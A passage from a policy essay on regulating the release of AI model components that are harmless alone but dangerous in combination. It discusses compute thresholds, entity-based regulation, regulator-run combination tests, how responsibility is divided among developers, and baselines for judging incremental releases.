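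The shortcut's reliability depends on the team's skill. If the team fails, outsiders can't tell whether the parts are harmless together or the team combined them badly. Somebody may find a better method a year after the weights are public. The team also can't test parts that don't exist yet. An eleventh component would form 1,023 new combinations with the first ten, and the whole test would need repeating.

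The EU's code partly requires this kind of testing. Developers who sign it must consider whether risks could come from a model's access to tools, including other AI models, or from its interactions with other AI systems. They must test the model with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it have. During testing, they must give the model the tools and supporting software they plan to use with it. They must also include any that they know people already use with similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model.

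In practice this keeps the search manageable, because developers only have to test combinations that somebody plans or already uses. A company that designs a planning model to direct its own coding model would have to test them together. It wouldn't have to anticipate what others build later, though the code calls for developers to keep monitoring a model after release, for example by watching software repositories and public forums.

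Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the testing of models from eight leading developers with this requirement. The methods it records include giving a model a more flexible computing budget and reporting results over five attempts. Both are good ways to avoid underestimating a single model, but neither would show what that model can do when combined with another company's model.

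The larger gap is in who has to test. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. If a developer publishes four components of 4 × 10^24 operations each, every component is normally exempt from these tests because it is below the threshold. The code lets a developer file a single report on several models when the risks of one can't be understood without the others. One improvement would be to make that report compulsory when a developer designs components to work together, and to use their combined size to decide whether it is due.

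### Regulating the company

Dean Ball had argued that compute thresholds were easy to evade. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies rather than individual models. The law would cover companies that spend a large amount on AI research and development, for example more than $1 billion a year. A covered company might regularly have to disclose any major new capability it had found in its systems, and any decision likely to create one. This would apply whether the company called the decision a new model, an update or a way of connecting old models.

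They give an example that would fit in a classification manual. A developer has a powerful model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge. The danger comes from combining the two. A rule for large models might not cover the weaker one, but a rule for the company would cover both.

Splitting a model doesn't get a company under this kind of threshold, because the company spends about the same on three components as on one large model. It could instead divide the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for instance in banking and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their reply is fair for the five to ten American companies they have in mind.

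The proposal does little about small developers. At the European study's price, the compute for four models of 4 × 10^24 operations costs roughly $11 million, so a company could train such a set many times over without coming near $1 billion. The proposal does even less about independent developers. Twenty companies that each spend $60 million together spend $1.2 billion, but the law would cover none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would include closely related companies that act in concert, which might cover a consortium but not twenty unrelated companies whose models happen to fit together. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous systems from developers behind the frontier. They mainly suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

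A rule that applies only when a developer meets both kinds of threshold can let large companies, too, avoid it by splitting their training among models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal regulation, covers a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Splitting doesn't help a developer avoid the spending condition, which counts all its models together, but it does help with the compute condition, which applies to each model separately. A company could spend about $3 billion on fifty models of 9 × 10^25 operations each and never be covered. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this, but it would also cover some companies that train a great many small, unrelated models.

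*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also mentions a threshold based on a model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. This could cover a small developer whose component became popular, but only after the release.

For independent developers, the most promising idea may be a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which was proposed in Lawfare for other purposes. Its rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. It could compare its members' planned releases in confidence, which competitors can't easily do for themselves. It would have the same gap as the DNA suppliers' checks, because it couldn't see the plans of anyone outside it.

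### Making the regulator name the combination

Any test that can stop a harmless component raises the problem that Pozen found in the mosaic cases. If a regulator can block a model because it might be dangerous when combined with an unnamed other model, nobody can prove the regulator wrong. There will always be another possible combination, including ones with models that don't exist yet.

The US government already restricts releases without explaining its standards. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a government directive, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). In August, the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the measures testers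 would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Large companies had seen it by then, but open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

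Officials were worried about what each of these models could do by itself, especially in finding software flaws, so they weren't applying mosaic theory. But a developer who can't see the standard for one model would have even less chance of disputing a claim about a combination.

One remedy is to require the regulator to name the combination and demonstrate its danger by testing it with and without the new component. An agency could run the same kind of test on a document before releasing it. A skilled team would attempt a dangerous task with public models alone, then with the new component added. Suppose the team succeeds 15% of the time without the component and 60% of the time with it. The 45-point difference is the case for holding the component back. The developer can respond with its own experiment. If the team still succeeds 55% of the time with a public model in the component's place,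 holding the component back would achieve very little. Halperin had no comparable way to answer the CIA about its lawyers' bills.

The regulator needs time to test a combination. ARI proposes emergency orders that take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government would only have to file its request within the three days, but that is far too little time for a careful test. Testing before release would be better. O'Brien reports that an executive order from June lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A full evaluation takes twenty business days, or four weeks, so one would just fit.

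A demonstration is also a set of instructions for doing the dangerous thing, so the regulator can't safely publish it. The regulator could show the evidence to a judge in private, as the NSA did in *Halkin*, but a judge alone is unlikely to spot a badly run experiment, so the developer should be able to send an expert, sworn to secrecy, to try to repeat the result.

The remedy fails when the missing part doesn't exist yet. Suppose officials expect someone to publish a suitable planning model next month. They can't demonstrate the combination today, so they must allow the current component's release, and the planning model's developer may be abroad or anonymous. A reasonable exception would let the regulator build a rough substitute and test with that. If it can build one quickly, other people probably can too, which is fairly good evidence that the danger is close. Otherwise, the fear is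 too speculative to justify blocking a release.

Some dangerous combinations would still get through because the regulator's team wasn't skilled enough to find them. This would be a more serious problem for open weights than for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw. But the alternative would let officials block almost any model for as long as they like.

### Who answers for the last part?

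Suppose four unconnected developers publish components A, B, C and D, in that order. Any three are harmless together, but all four make a dangerous system. If we judge each release by what it added, D is responsible for all the danger. If D had come out first, C would be responsible instead, even though the components would be the same.

The Shapley value, a method from economics, removes the effect of order by averaging what each part adds over every possible order. Here each part comes last in a quarter of the orders, so each developer gets a quarter of the responsibility. That might be a fair way to divide compensation after an accident, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to allow the release of D, because the other three parts are already public and D is the only one anybody can still stop.

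It therefore makes sense to treat restricting a release and blaming its developer as separate questions. The regulator may have to hold back D, since that is the only step that would work, but D's developer has done nothing wrong by finishing last. It should face a penalty only if it knew about the combination, perhaps because the regulator had demonstrated it, and published D anyway. Anyone who misuses the finished system is responsible for doing so, whatever order the parts were released in. If one company published all four parts, it is responsible for the set.

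A rule that restricts only the last part released also gives developers a reason to hurry, because whoever publishes first is safe. A company could get a competitor's model blocked by releasing the parts that combine with it. Advance notice would reduce this problem. If the developers of C and D both had to tell the regulator a month ahead, officials could consider the two releases together and hold back whichever would be the smaller loss to the public.

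### What is already public

These comparisons all depend on what evaluators assume a user already has. Quist told people who classify information to assume that a reader knows everything already released. The natural equivalent for AI releases is to assume that the user has every downloadable model. Withholding a new component does not protect anyone if the component adds nothing to those models.

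This baseline rises with every release, which allows a new kind of splitting. Suppose the regulator holds back a component only if it raises the success rate on a dangerous task by at least 10 percentage points over what public models can already do. Seven releases that each add 8 points would take the rate from 15% to 71%, and none of them would be held back.

Evaluators could catch this with a fixed baseline. If they measured every release in a year against the models that were public on January 1, the second of the seven would show a rise of 16 points. But if a foreign company published a model in March that could do the task by itself, every later component would look dangerous against the January baseline, even one that made no difference.

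The regulator could use both baselines. It would review a component when the total rise since January reached 10 points, and block it only if the component also added a measurable amount to what was public that day. The second of the seven releases would fail both parts of the test. If a component added nothing to what was public after the foreign model came out, it would fail only the first part, and its developer could publish it. Someone could still split a system into steps too small to measure, but that would take many more releases.

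The EU's code has a partial safeguard against the same drift. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model that is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either be older than the code or have gone through a full risk assessment, so a developer can't easily justify each model by pointing to a slightly weaker one that wasn't fully assessed. A model can also lose its reference status, and the discovery of a dangerous combination would be a good reason to remove it. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the assessment it skipped, which is a long time if the weights are already public.
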